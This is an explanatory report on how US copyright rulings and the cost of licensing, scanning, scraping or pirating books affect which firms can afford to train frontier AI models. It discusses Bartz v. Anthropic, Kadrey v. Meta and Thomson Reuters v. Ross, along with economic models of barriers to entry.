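# How Data Acquisition Rules Affect Who Can Afford to Build Frontier AI Models

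## Four ways to obtain training data, and what counts as a barrier to entry

Companies that build large AI models train them on enormous collections of text, much of it copyrighted. They get this text in four main ways: licensing it from rights holders, buying printed copies and scanning them, scraping web pages, and downloading it from pirate sites. US law treats these methods differently, so two firms with the same book can owe very different sums depending only on how each got its copy.

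A firm can buy a used copy of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, cut off the binding and scan the pages. Under a 2025 ruling by a federal court in California, it owes nothing beyond the shop price. A firm that instead downloads the novel from Library Genesis, a "shadow library" of unauthorised copies, pays nothing at first but risks a claim of $750 to $150,000. The ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, records that the AI developer Anthropic did both, holding five pirated copies of *The Herd* and at least one that it had bought and scanned. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its pirated books, or about $3,000 each by the estimate in the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026).

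Gaps of that size could decide who gets to build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their day. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) quotes a warning from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that paying to license even a fraction of the necessary content would be "prohibitive for all but the deepest-pocketed AI developers". The firm invests in AI start-ups and so has a stake in the answer, but its worry is reasonable.

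### What developers need text for

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its "weights") to make that token more likely. Post-training then uses a smaller amount of carefully chosen material to shape the model's skills and behaviour, such as following instructions or writing code. Pretraining often takes orders of magnitude more data and computing power, according to the U.S. Copyright Office, though the line between the stages is blurry. Apple, for instance, started its models on bulk web text and moved over several stages to a mixture with better, longer and licensed documents.

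Developers also need text after training ends, because a model's training data doesn't cover later events. When a user asks about something recent, the surrounding software searches the web, copies the top results and passes them to the model along with the question, a process called retrieval. In the US Copyright Office's example, when a user asks Anthropic's Claude which show won the drama prize at the 2024 Emmys, the system can send queries to the search engine Brave and pull in the full text of articles from CBS and Billboard. PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate* reports that the Office counts retrieval as copying too. Retrieval is also a running expense because developers have to keep acquiring news as it is published, whereas they can buy a library once.

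The court in *Bartz* described pretraining across "trillions of word fragments", or tokens. Assuming a full-length book runs to roughly 100,000 tokens, a trillion tokens is ten million books. In 2022 Google researchers trained a model on more than two billion documents, including four million books. The books were about one in five hundred of the documents but around a fifth of the collection by size. On the same assumption, the books came to 400 billion tokens and the whole collection to about two trillion.

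Books also tend to be good text because somebody has edited them. The court found that Anthropic became convinced books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. This is why so much money is at stake in a dispute over novels and popular science, even though the web holds far more words.

### The four routes, and two sources outside them

**Licensed data** is material that a developer uses under a contract with someone entitled to grant permission. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that the publisher HarperCollins licensed books for AI training at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. A licence can also give a developer text that competitors can't get.

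**Purchased and scanned** text comes from physical copies the developer buys on the open market. In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and turned to distributors and retailers. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors stripped the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

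**Scraping** is the automated copying of web pages, usually without an agreement with the site. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages gathered over 17 years, instead of crawling the web themselves. Common Crawl and other scraped collections made up 82% of the training mix for GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020.

**Pirated** text comes from shadow libraries and similar collections. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis in June 2021. With other collections, the company's total passed seven million copies.

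These labels describe copies of a work, not the work itself, which is why *The Herd* could be obtained by two routes at once. The labels can also overlap. The Pile, a public dataset used to train several language models, included both Wikipedia, whose text is often free to reuse, and Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books, so anyone who downloaded the full dataset got both. Developers often call data "publicly available", which may mean only that a file is somewhere on the internet.

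Data that a company collects from its own users and text that it pays people to write fit none of the four routes. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes 2025), a volume written by economists for the Copyright Office, notes that Google holds billions of Gmail messages that most rivals could never obtain. Mercor, which connects AI developers with paid experts in specialist fields, has annual recurring revenue of $450 million. Paid writing can replace books, but at a cost. Judge William Alsup, who decided *Bartz*, observed that Anthropic could have trained without any books if it had spent more on things like staff writers, engineers and electricity.

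### What the law charges for

Copyright gives an owner control over copying, but not over reading a work or learning facts and techniques from it. Training a model involves copying at nearly every step. In *Bartz* the court described a working copy of each selected book, then a cleaned copy, then a version converted into tokens, which Anthropic copied repeatedly during training. In the Copyright Office's view, deleting the files afterwards doesn't undo the infringement. Each act of copying needs either permission or a legal excuse, so a developer can train a model lawfully and still be liable for how it acquired the books, which is roughly what the court found in *Bartz*.

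The usual excuse in the United States is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it does something different from the original;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

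A judge weighs the four fair use factors together, without a scoring formula. How the developer got its copy isn't one of them. The Copyright Office considers unlawful access under the purpose and character of the use, but the statute doesn't specify how much weight it should get.

If a fair use defense fails, the copyright owner can claim either actual losses plus the infringer's profits or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The Copyright Act's chapter on these rules appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*. Statutory damages ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court may award up to $150,000 for wilful infringement, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. Each work counts once, so five pirated copies of *The Herd* in one lawsuit would lead to one award. Only works with registered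 copyrights qualify for statutory damages, and the economists in Lutes note that these are probably a very small share of what developers have copied.

The range of statutory damages does not depend on the infringer's size. A judge has discretion within it, but a start-up that copies a million registered books faces the same minimum as Google would. The court can also order the infringer to stop, or to destroy the copies.

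Contracts create a separate liability. Many websites post terms of use that forbid scraping, and a site can sue for breach even if the copying would be fair use under copyright law. The claim may fail if the scraper never agreed to the terms, or if federal copyright law overrides a contract that only restricts copying. A licensee that exceeds its licence can also face a contract claim. Statutory damages don't apply to breach of contract, so the amount a court might award is harder to predict.

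### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

People who call data costs a barrier to entry can mean either of two things.

The economist Joe Bain, who coined the term "barrier to entry" in 1956, later defined it as "some source of disadvantage to potential entrants as compared with established firms". In practice, he counted any lasting advantage that lets established firms keep prices above cost in the long run without attracting newcomers. George Stigler defined a barrier more narrowly, as a cost that newcomers must bear but established firms do not. Both definitions appear in a US government note to the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005).

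Definitions of a barrier to entry disagree about a data fee that every firm pays. Schmalensee's *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (2004) models a market with one existing firm. Any newcomer must first make a payment it can't recover, and after that, serving customers costs nothing. Each firm chooses how much to sell given what the others sell. If total demand is 1 minus the price, then with *N* newcomers every firm earns 1/(*N* + 2)² before its fixed payment. If a firm alone in the market would earn $900 million, for example, two firms would earn $400 million each, and three would earn $225 million each.

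If the law makes every firm, including the established one, pay $500 million for training data, the established firm keeps $400 million of the $900 million it earns. A rival would earn only $400 million, less than the fee, so it stays out. Stigler would see no barrier to entry because both firms pay the same fee, but Bain would see a high one because the monopoly can keep charging monopoly prices. If the fee is $300 million, exactly one rival enters. If there is no fee, firms keep entering until competition drives the price down to nearly nothing.

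If the established firm had instead collected its text for free, before anyone enforced the rule, and only newcomers had to pay the $500 million, Stigler would agree that there is a barrier. The number of rivals would still be zero, because a rival's decision depends on its own fee, not on what the established firm paid. Schmalensee concludes that the entrant's own unrecoverable cost is the sensible measure for antitrust purposes. US courts have also mostly used definitions closer to Bain's, and Bain's is more useful for judging who can afford to build an AI model. Stigler's definition still matters because this economic model leaves out financing, and a firm that avoided a $500 million bill has $500 million more to spend on chips.

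Whether a data payment is fixed and unrecoverable can matter as much as its size. Licence fees usually are both, and so is the cost of books whose pages have been thrown away. Ed Newton-Rex, who commented to the Copyright Office in favour of licensing, suggested that developers could share revenue with rights holders instead of paying upfront. In Schmalensee's model, a modest share of revenue would not keep newcomers out, because they would owe money only on what they had earned.

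A rule that applies to everyone can also burden mainly one kind of firm. The US note to the OECD gives the example of state proposals to let only lawyers supervise house sales, which would shut out non-lawyers who charge less. In AI, the burden may fall mainly on open-source projects. They often rely on volunteers, and if they publish their training data, they need licences that cover public release as well as use.

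### The cost of a route

A simple sum puts the four routes on one scale:

*cost of a route = purchase price + (probability of liability × works copied × damages per work)*

If buying and scanning a used book costs $10, a guess for illustration, a million books would cost $10 million, plus whatever legal risk remains. Pirating them has no purchase price, but at the $3,000 per book of the Anthropic settlement, certain liability would cost $3 billion, and a 10% chance of liability would have an expected cost of $300 million. Piracy is cheaper only if the chance of having to pay is below about 1 in 300, or 1 in 75 at the statutory minimum of $750.

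Licensing all million titles at the HarperCollins price would cost $5 billion, more than a developer would pay to settle after being caught pirating them. This weakens the case that the settlement will push developers towards licences, although publishers might charge less per title for a million of them. Buying and scanning the books is far cheaper than either, but its legality rests on a single trial court's ruling. If a developer saw even a 1% chance of being held liable at $3,000 a book, that would add $30 million in expected cost, three times the price of the books. Scraping is the hardest to price because the pages cost almost nothing, but the number of works is vast and the probability of liability is uncertain.

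That probability depends partly on whether anyone finds out. Many developers don't disclose what they train on, and an owner who can't detect copying can't sue over it. The calculation also omits the cost of lawyers and negotiators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" as the reason for not buying books in the first place. And although a 10% chance of a $3 billion bill averages out to $300 million, the firm will pay either nothing or the full $3 billion, which many firms could not survive.

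Everything so far assumes a developer that, like frontier developers, pretrains a model from scratch on trillions of tokens and competes with rivals who keep raising the standard. Developers who build on an existing model need far less data, because someone else has already gathered most of it. Perplexity and Nvidia, for example, made their own products by further training Llama 3 models, whose weights Meta had released. The makers of SaulLM-7B, a model for legal work, also started from an existing model and added legal text. The amount of data needed to train a model from scratch also varies widely. Rightsify, a music company, told the Copyright Office that 1,000 songs are enough to train a rudimentary music model, while a commercially viable one needs at least a million.

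The U.S. Copyright Office concedes that licensing will always be easier for firms with more money, and that the effect grows with the number of works. It adds in a footnote that licences may not be a small developer's largest expense, because the developer also has to pay for computing power. The cost of data could therefore ruin a start-up that wants to build a modest model but make no difference at the frontier, because the same start-up could never have paid for the chips needed there. A data rule changes who builds frontier models only if some firm could pay for everything except the data.

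## What US courts have ruled about how data was obtained

Federal judges in the United States have ruled on AI training and fair use in three important cases. Authors sued Anthropic and Meta in San Francisco, and both companies won on the question of training within two days of each other in June 2025. Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up that had closed in 2021, lost in a federal appeals court in September 2026. The judges' reasons had little to do with company size, so the fact that two rich companies won and a small one lost is weak evidence that copyright shuts out newcomers. Those reasons do much to determine what each way of acquiring data costs.

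### Bartz v. Anthropic: training, scanning and piracy

In his order of 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup considered separately whether Anthropic's copying was fair use in training its models, in scanning purchased books and in building a library of pirated books.

Alsup readily accepted the use of books for training, which he called "exceedingly transformative", the courts' term for copying that serves a new purpose. People buy novels to read them, whereas Anthropic copied them to work out statistical relationships between words and build a machine that writes new text. The authors said that Claude had memorised parts of their books, and Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that it had. But they never claimed that any user had received an infringing copy from Claude, and Anthropic ran filters to prevent this. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if infringing text had reached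 users.

The authors also argued that training hurt their sales because Claude would help people produce many competing books, and that Anthropic had deprived them of licence fees. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well also leads to competing books, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from that competition. He also held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to a market in licences for training.

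Alsup ruled that scanning the printed books was fair use on narrower grounds. He treated it as a change of format, since Anthropic had bought each book and destroyed the paper copy after scanning, so the digital file replaced it. The files saved storage space and made the text searchable, and Alsup saw no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold them to anyone outside the company.

Those details matter a lot for a small developer. Suppose ten start-ups together buy one copy of each of a million books and share the scans. At the $10 a book assumed earlier, each would pay $1 million instead of $10 million. But most of them would then hold scans of books they had never owned in print, and Alsup's reasoning wouldn't cover that. It also wouldn't cover an open-source project that publishes its scans. Each firm has to buy its own library, so every newcomer pays again for books the industry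 could have bought once. Buying and scanning also works only for text sold on paper.

But Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the pirated library of more than seven million copies. Anthropic argued that it had downloaded the books in order to train on them, so the same defence should cover the downloads. Alsup noted that the company had kept all the files as a permanent, general-purpose library, including books it had decided never to train on. He wrote that pirating a book one could have bought is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a developer trains on the file at once and then deletes it. Buying the same book later wouldn't cancel the liability, though it might reduce the damages.

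Alsup didn't find Anthropic liable for the library. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and he denied the request on that point and ordered a trial. The company settled for $1.5 billion before the trial began, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

No other court has to follow the *Bartz* ruling, though other judges may adopt its reasoning. In *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the Supreme Court noted that a federal trial court's decision doesn't bind even the judge who wrote it in a later case. Federal trial courts must follow the appeals court for their region, which for California is the Ninth Circuit, but the settlement kept that court from reviewing *Bartz*.

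### Kadrey v. Meta: market dilution

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court also ruled for a developer, but he disagreed with Alsup about piracy and market harm. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had looked into licensing books and discussed spending up to $100 million, but found that publishers often didn't hold the rights it needed. It then downloaded the books from shadow libraries.

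Alsup had judged the downloading as a separate use. Chhabria judged it by its ultimate purpose, and since he found training highly transformative, he found the downloading transformative too. The pirated source could still have counted against Meta as evidence of bad faith, although Chhabria doubted that good faith still matters much in fair use. It would also have counted against Meta if its downloads had helped keep the shadow libraries going, but the plaintiffs offered no evidence of that. Alsup thus considered downloading a novel from Library Genesis to train a model close to indefensible, while Chhabria treated it as part of a fair use. Given this split, a developer in San Francisco could have justified almost any estimate of the probability of liability for piracy in the cost formula set out earlier.

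Chhabria was much harder on developers when he considered the market for books. The plaintiffs had argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but tests couldn't get it to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. He rejected their claim for lost licence fees as circular. He thought they had neglected a much better argument, which he called market dilution. A model trained on novels can generate huge numbers of new ones, and readers who buy those will buy fewer of the originals, even if the new novels don't copy a single sentence. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was inapt because no class of children could produce competing books at that speed or volume.

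Meta won because its expert found that Llama had no effect on the plaintiffs' sales, and the plaintiffs offered no real evidence of market dilution. Judge Chhabria wrote that his ruling didn't mean Meta's training was lawful, only that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments" and hadn't presented evidence to support the right one. He expected that developers would need permission to train on copyrighted works in many circumstances.

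If another court accepts the market dilution argument with good evidence behind it, buying and scanning will no longer be a safe route, because the harm comes from what the model writes, and paying for the training copy doesn't prevent that. The four routes would then carry much the same legal risk, and developers would need licences for whatever kinds of writing their models can replace. It's doubtful that a start-up with few users would escape this risk, even though it dilutes the market very little, because the Supreme Court has told judges to ask what would happen to the market if everybody did what the defendant did.

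Meta had warned that a ruling for the authors would hold back the technology. Chhabria found this ridiculous. He reasoned that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from these models would find a way to pay for books if they needed them as badly as they said. That is a fair answer to Meta, but it doesn't address a firm that hopes to earn billions and hasn't yet, and nobody in the case represented such a firm.

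The ruling also left open a claim about torrenting, which Meta used to download many of the files. Torrent users exchange pieces of a file, so a computer downloading a book normally uploads parts of it to strangers too. The plaintiffs say Meta distributed their books this way. A fair use defence for training doesn't obviously cover distributing copies, so Meta could still lose on this claim.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: the first appellate ruling

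Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers pay to search court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a case, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Ross built a rival search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million public court opinions. It was much simpler than Claude or Llama because it generated no text of its own.

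Ross hired LegalEase Solutions to produce about 25,000 memos that would teach the engine which passages answer which questions. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers based many of the questions on headnotes written by editors at Westlaw, Ross's competitor. The "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes, so the engine was in effect learning from the editors' judgement.

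In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that Thomson Reuters's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them wasn't fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the three-judge panel, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 where the memo question closely resembled the headnote and differed from the court's wording. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts himself and kept only those on which he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

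Ross's main argument was that its customers never saw a headnote, because it used headnotes only to train a tool that showed people public documents. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the panel's answer factor by factor. Ross used the headnotes to build a tool that helps researchers find relevant law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for. The intermediate training step made the use "minimally transformative, at best". Google could scan whole libraries because its book search served a different purpose from the books and might send readers to buy them, while Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw.

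Ross also relied on older software cases, which let programmers copy code when they had no other way to reach the functional parts that copyright doesn't protect. But Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions, and it used headnotes because that was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the panel wrote. Ross also pointed out that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, as Brinsa reports. The panel rejected this argument, saying that Ross needed none of the headnotes and that each one is a complete work.

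The remark about ease could cause trouble for frontier developers. Anthropic's chief executive wanted to avoid the "slog" of buying books, which is an argument from ease. A developer with trillions of tokens needs a great many books but can't claim to need any particular one. It will always lose on necessity if a court tests each work separately, but may well win if the court considers the whole collection. The Ross panel didn't have to choose between these approaches because the free alternative covered everything Ross wanted.

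The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. It can also affect companies based elsewhere, because many American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, and a copyright owner can generally sue a company in the state where it is incorporated.

### Did the Third Circuit recognise a market for training data?

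In the ruling under appeal, *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) reversed his 2023 decision to leave fair use to a jury. He found that Ross, which competed with Westlaw, had harmed both the market for legal research and a potential market for data to train legal AI. He wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025), so it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools.

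Fair use is a defence, so Ross bore the burden of proof. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Ross lost this factor because it lacked evidence that it wasn't building a substitute, or that no potential market for training data existed. It's hard for anyone to prove that a market will never exist, and Ross had to try four years after it went out of business.

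Thomson Reuters defended both findings on appeal. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* describes the company's claim that Ross had damaged both Westlaw subscriptions and an "emerging licensing market," and the judges heard argument in June 2026 on whether such a licensing market exists. According to Brinsa, they found market harm because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. A court that finds direct substitution does not need to rely on a second market in training data. On that account, the affirmance supports Bibas's result but does not endorse his sentence about potential markets, so the case does not settle whether lost training fees count as market harm.

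People on both sides want the Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* to mean more than it does. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, a lobby for rights holders, Madigan takes the view stated in the title. Authors Alliance, a group of authors that had backed Ross, calls the decision a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the panel stressed this wasn't a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases anyway. Madigan's warning seems most justified where a model does the same job as its source, such as summarising the news for people who would otherwise read a newspaper. A general-purpose chatbot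 differs from a novel much more than Ross's product did from Westlaw.

### Ross as a newcomer

Of the companies in these cases, Ross most resembles the kind of firm that Andreessen Horowitz worries about. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto entered an IBM competition with an idea for legal search and founded Ross to pursue it. They asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to Westlaw's content, but it refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then went to LegalEase, launched its product, advertised it against Westlaw and won over some law firms. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut its platform down the next year, citing the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

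Ross closed in 2021, four years before any judge ruled against it on fair use. As late as 2023, Judge Bibas thought a jury might side with it. Ross said the cost of the lawsuit forced it to close. Legal fees don't fall in proportion to a defendant's size, so they burden small firms most. Statutory damages might not have been large, because the Copyright Act counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and Thomson Reuters may turn out to own a few large compilations rather than thousands of small works. Even winning wouldn't have saved Ross unless it could first have paid for five or six years of lawyers.

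Economic arguments about data usually focus on whether a newcomer can afford the fee, but Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to Ross, so the fee never became the issue. Thomson Reuters also trained its own AI search feature, WestSearch Plus, on the same headnotes. An owner that competes with its would-be customers has a strong reason to refuse them, and the law mostly allows it to. Few frontier developers face this problem so directly, because most book publishers don't build language models. Google is an exception among data owners, because it owns YouTube and also builds frontier models.

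There's a good case against treating Ross as a victim, though. It could legally have paid lawyers to write 25,000 questions from public opinions, although that would have been slow and expensive. Thomson Reuters had already paid its editors to do similar work, so making Ross do the same is hardly a barrier in Stigler's sense. Brinsa notes from the opinion that Ross tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the terms of use, and that one employee asked about an account while posing as a solo practitioner. It also isn't clear that customers lost a cheaper service. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross undercut it, but the opinion describes Ross's prices as "in line with" Westlaw's.

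Lawyers questioned witnesses under oath and obtained internal messages, so the refusal, the workaround and the motive are about as well documented as such things ever are. The evidence for why Ross closed is much weaker, because it comes from Ross itself and the court had no need to ask whether the company would have run out of money anyway. Start-ups that gave up after seeing the price of data leave no court file, and neither do those that paid and did fine, so the number of small defendants is a very poor measure of how many newcomers the rules keep out. Newer firms do seem to think the question matters to them, since a group of them backed Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), though they would also save money if Ross won.

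### The circularity argument

Under the fourth fair use factor, a court asks whether the copying harms the market for a work. A copyright owner can always claim to have lost the license fee that the copier didn't pay. But the copier owes that fee only if the copying isn't fair use, so counting it as harm assumes what the court is trying to decide.

Courts have known about this problem for decades and usually deal with it by counting only some lost licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for their own files. The federal appeals court in New York counted the lost fees because publishers had set up a clearing house that sold permission to photocopy. It said that fees count only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The same court later added that an owner can't gain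 control of a transformative use simply by offering licences for it.

That compromise could weaken the defence of start-ups that have signed no licences. If a working market counts against fair use, every licence that a rich developer signs is further evidence that the market works. The percentages here are invented, but suppose a start-up has scanned a million books and puts its chance of liability at 10%, at $3,000 a book. If a run of big licensing deals by other developers raises that chance to 15%, the expected cost of its library rises by $150 million. A large developer may welcome this effect, since its deals protect it and add to its rivals' legal risk.

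Whether deals work this way depends on the judge. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees at all, so under their rulings deals don't have this effect. Deals hardly matter under Bibas's approach either, because a potential market is enough and the owner needn't show a single deal. The effect is strongest under a test between the two, where fees count once a market has developed or is about to. *Texaco* used such a test, and the Copyright Office's 2025 report takes a similar view. The report would weigh the fourth factor against unlicensed training where licences are available to meet developers' needs.

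Much of the rights holders' reply is sound. They say first that the market for training licences already exists. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, in a brief for Thomson Reuters, wrote that Ross had undermined "an established licensing market", and *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) also supported Thomson Reuters on the market for training licences. The circularity argument would also exclude markets that everyone accepts. A novelist can sell film rights only because the law requires studios to buy them, and nobody thinks studios should therefore get them for nothing. And if lost fees could never count, developers could stop a market from forming just by declining to pay.

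This shows that counting fees is not simply a logical error. The point about entry still holds, because a legitimate fee can be more than a newcomer can pay. The reasoning also fits Ross badly, since Ross was willing to buy a licence and the owner refused to sell it one. The case for counting lost fees would be stronger if courts asked whether the defendant could have bought a licence. *Texaco* gives some support for this test, since the clearing house would have sold Texaco a licence. Under such a test, deals between large companies would weaken a start-up's defence only if the start-up could get similar terms.

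### Cases still open

The next ruling on a frontier model may come from a lawsuit over song lyrics. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO say that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in what Claude writes. They asked for summary judgment in March 2026 (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026), and Anthropic responded in April with its own motion. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company says that it trained on the lyrics along with billions of other works, that this is fair use, and that users are the ones who cause any lyrics to appear.

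Anthropic says it has no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. In their August response, the publishers argued that this defeats its defence, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). The Third Circuit's line about ease, which came six weeks later, fits their argument well but doesn't bind a court in California.

Judge Eumi Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. She seemed open to the defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute. Her remarks don't reliably predict her decision, but they suggest that it may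 depend more on what Claude produces than on how Anthropic obtained the lyrics.

On 4 November a judge dismissed the publishers' separate claims against Anthropic and Dario Amodei over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that the publishers may amend their complaint. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 a work, damages would be about $75 million for 499 songs and $3 billion for 20,000. Anthropic could pay the smaller sum without much trouble, but most start-ups couldn't pay even that.

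The US government also took a position, in a Justice Department statement on AI filed on 1 September 2026. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Ross cited the statement to the Third Circuit in support of its appeal, and that Thomson Reuters replied that it didn't support a fair use defence. The panel ruled against Ross within weeks. Courts consider the Justice Department's views but don't have to follow them, so a developer can't treat the government's support as permission to copy.

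The cases against OpenAI may matter most for the circularity argument. Authors and newspapers, including *The New York Times*, are suing the company in Manhattan, where *Texaco* is binding and summary judgment motions from September 2026 are pending. OpenAI has signed licences with several large publishers, which the plaintiffs can offer as proof that a market exists. OpenAI's best answer is that training is transformative, in which case the later New York decisions would exclude licence fees from the calculation. If the judge counts them anyway, developers that never signed a licence will face the same argument in New York, based on OpenAI's deals.

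## What economic models predict about data rights and entry

Court rulings affect both the amount and the form of developers' payments for data, and the form can matter as much as the amount. If two hypothetical developers with annual revenues of $20 billion and $1 billion must each pay a flat $300 million for training data, the larger firm spends 1.5% of its revenue and the smaller one 30%. If each must pay 2% of revenue instead, the larger firm owes $400 million and the smaller one $20 million.

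The revenue charge raises less money in total than the two flat fees, but it would be easier on the small firm even if it raised the same amount. At about 2.9%, the charge would bring data owners the same $600 million, and the small firm would still owe less than $30 million. The firm would also owe nothing until it had made some sales.

A revenue charge can still hurt a developer with low margins, because it takes the same share of sales from both firms but a larger share of the low-margin firm's profit. A 2% charge takes a tenth of the profit of a developer that keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales, and all the profit of one that keeps two cents.

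A fee per book or per token depends on how much text a developer trains on. A newcomer at the frontier needs roughly as much text as the market leader, so it would pay about the same, however few customers it has. Statutory damages have the same effect because courts award them per work. The HarperCollins licence and the Anthropic settlement are therefore both much closer to the flat $300 million than to the 2%.

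Three recent formal models of AI and copyright were built mainly to study what happens to the people whose work AI learns from. Each model has only one developer, so it can't show whether a rule keeps out a second. The models are still useful for showing what different payment rules do, and some of the rules the papers favour would be much harder on newcomers than others.

### When developers can't negotiate

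In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) assumes that AI developers and copyright holders can't negotiate at all, because a large model trains on too many works. The mathematics is in a working paper with the same title (Gans 2024).

The players are a large number of content owners, one AI provider and the public. Each owner decides how much to spend on making good work. The provider decides how good a model to train, and better content makes training cheaper. Once the model is released, some users can get from it what they would otherwise have bought from a content owner. Gans calls this leakage. Nobody knows in advance which owners will lose sales this way.

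With no copyright protection, the AI provider trains on everything, and content owners spend less on quality because they expect leakage. With full protection, the provider uses none of the content because the potential damages are too large. The owners then spend more on quality, but the AI model is worse.

Which outcome is better for society depends on two quantities. One is average leakage, *r*, the probability that someone using the model can get a given work without buying it. The other is *γ*, which measures how strongly good content reduces the cost of training. With the particular cost functions that Gans chose, having no protection is better when

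*γ > r² / (2(1 − r))*

If *r* is 0.5, so that the AI model can replace a purchase half the time, *γ* has to be above 0.25 for free use to be the better option. This threshold is low, since at that value the content reduces the cost of training a model of given quality by only about 3%. It is low partly because free use lets people who would never have bought the work read it, which is a gain in the economic model.

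It also does better because the alternative in this model, full protection, means that no content gets used. In practice, developers have signed licences with large publishers. The assumption that nobody can negotiate is much more realistic for millions of bloggers than for a large publisher such as HarperCollins.

Gans proposes a rule that can do better than either full copyright or no protection. The provider trains on whatever it likes. After the model's release, owners can see their lost sales, and those whose losses exceed a set threshold can collect their lost profits. The provider can use all the data, and owners invest more than they would with no protection because they expect compensation for serious harm. Gans finds that a lower threshold is better, even down to zero, so long as the provider can pay the damages and stay in business. He likens this rule to taxing something harmful,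 and full copyright to banning it.

US fair use already works after the fact, since a developer trains first and learns later whether it was allowed to. Under Gans's rule, damages equal the profits that owners lost, so a newcomer with few users would presumably owe little, but US statutory damages start at $750 for most registered works however few people use the model. A judgment after the fact could therefore be the gentlest rule for a start-up or the most dangerous, depending on how damages are calculated. Gans's model has only one AI provider, so it can't show which firms would survive, but a firm with little cash would presumably be the first to fail the condition that the provider can pay its damages.

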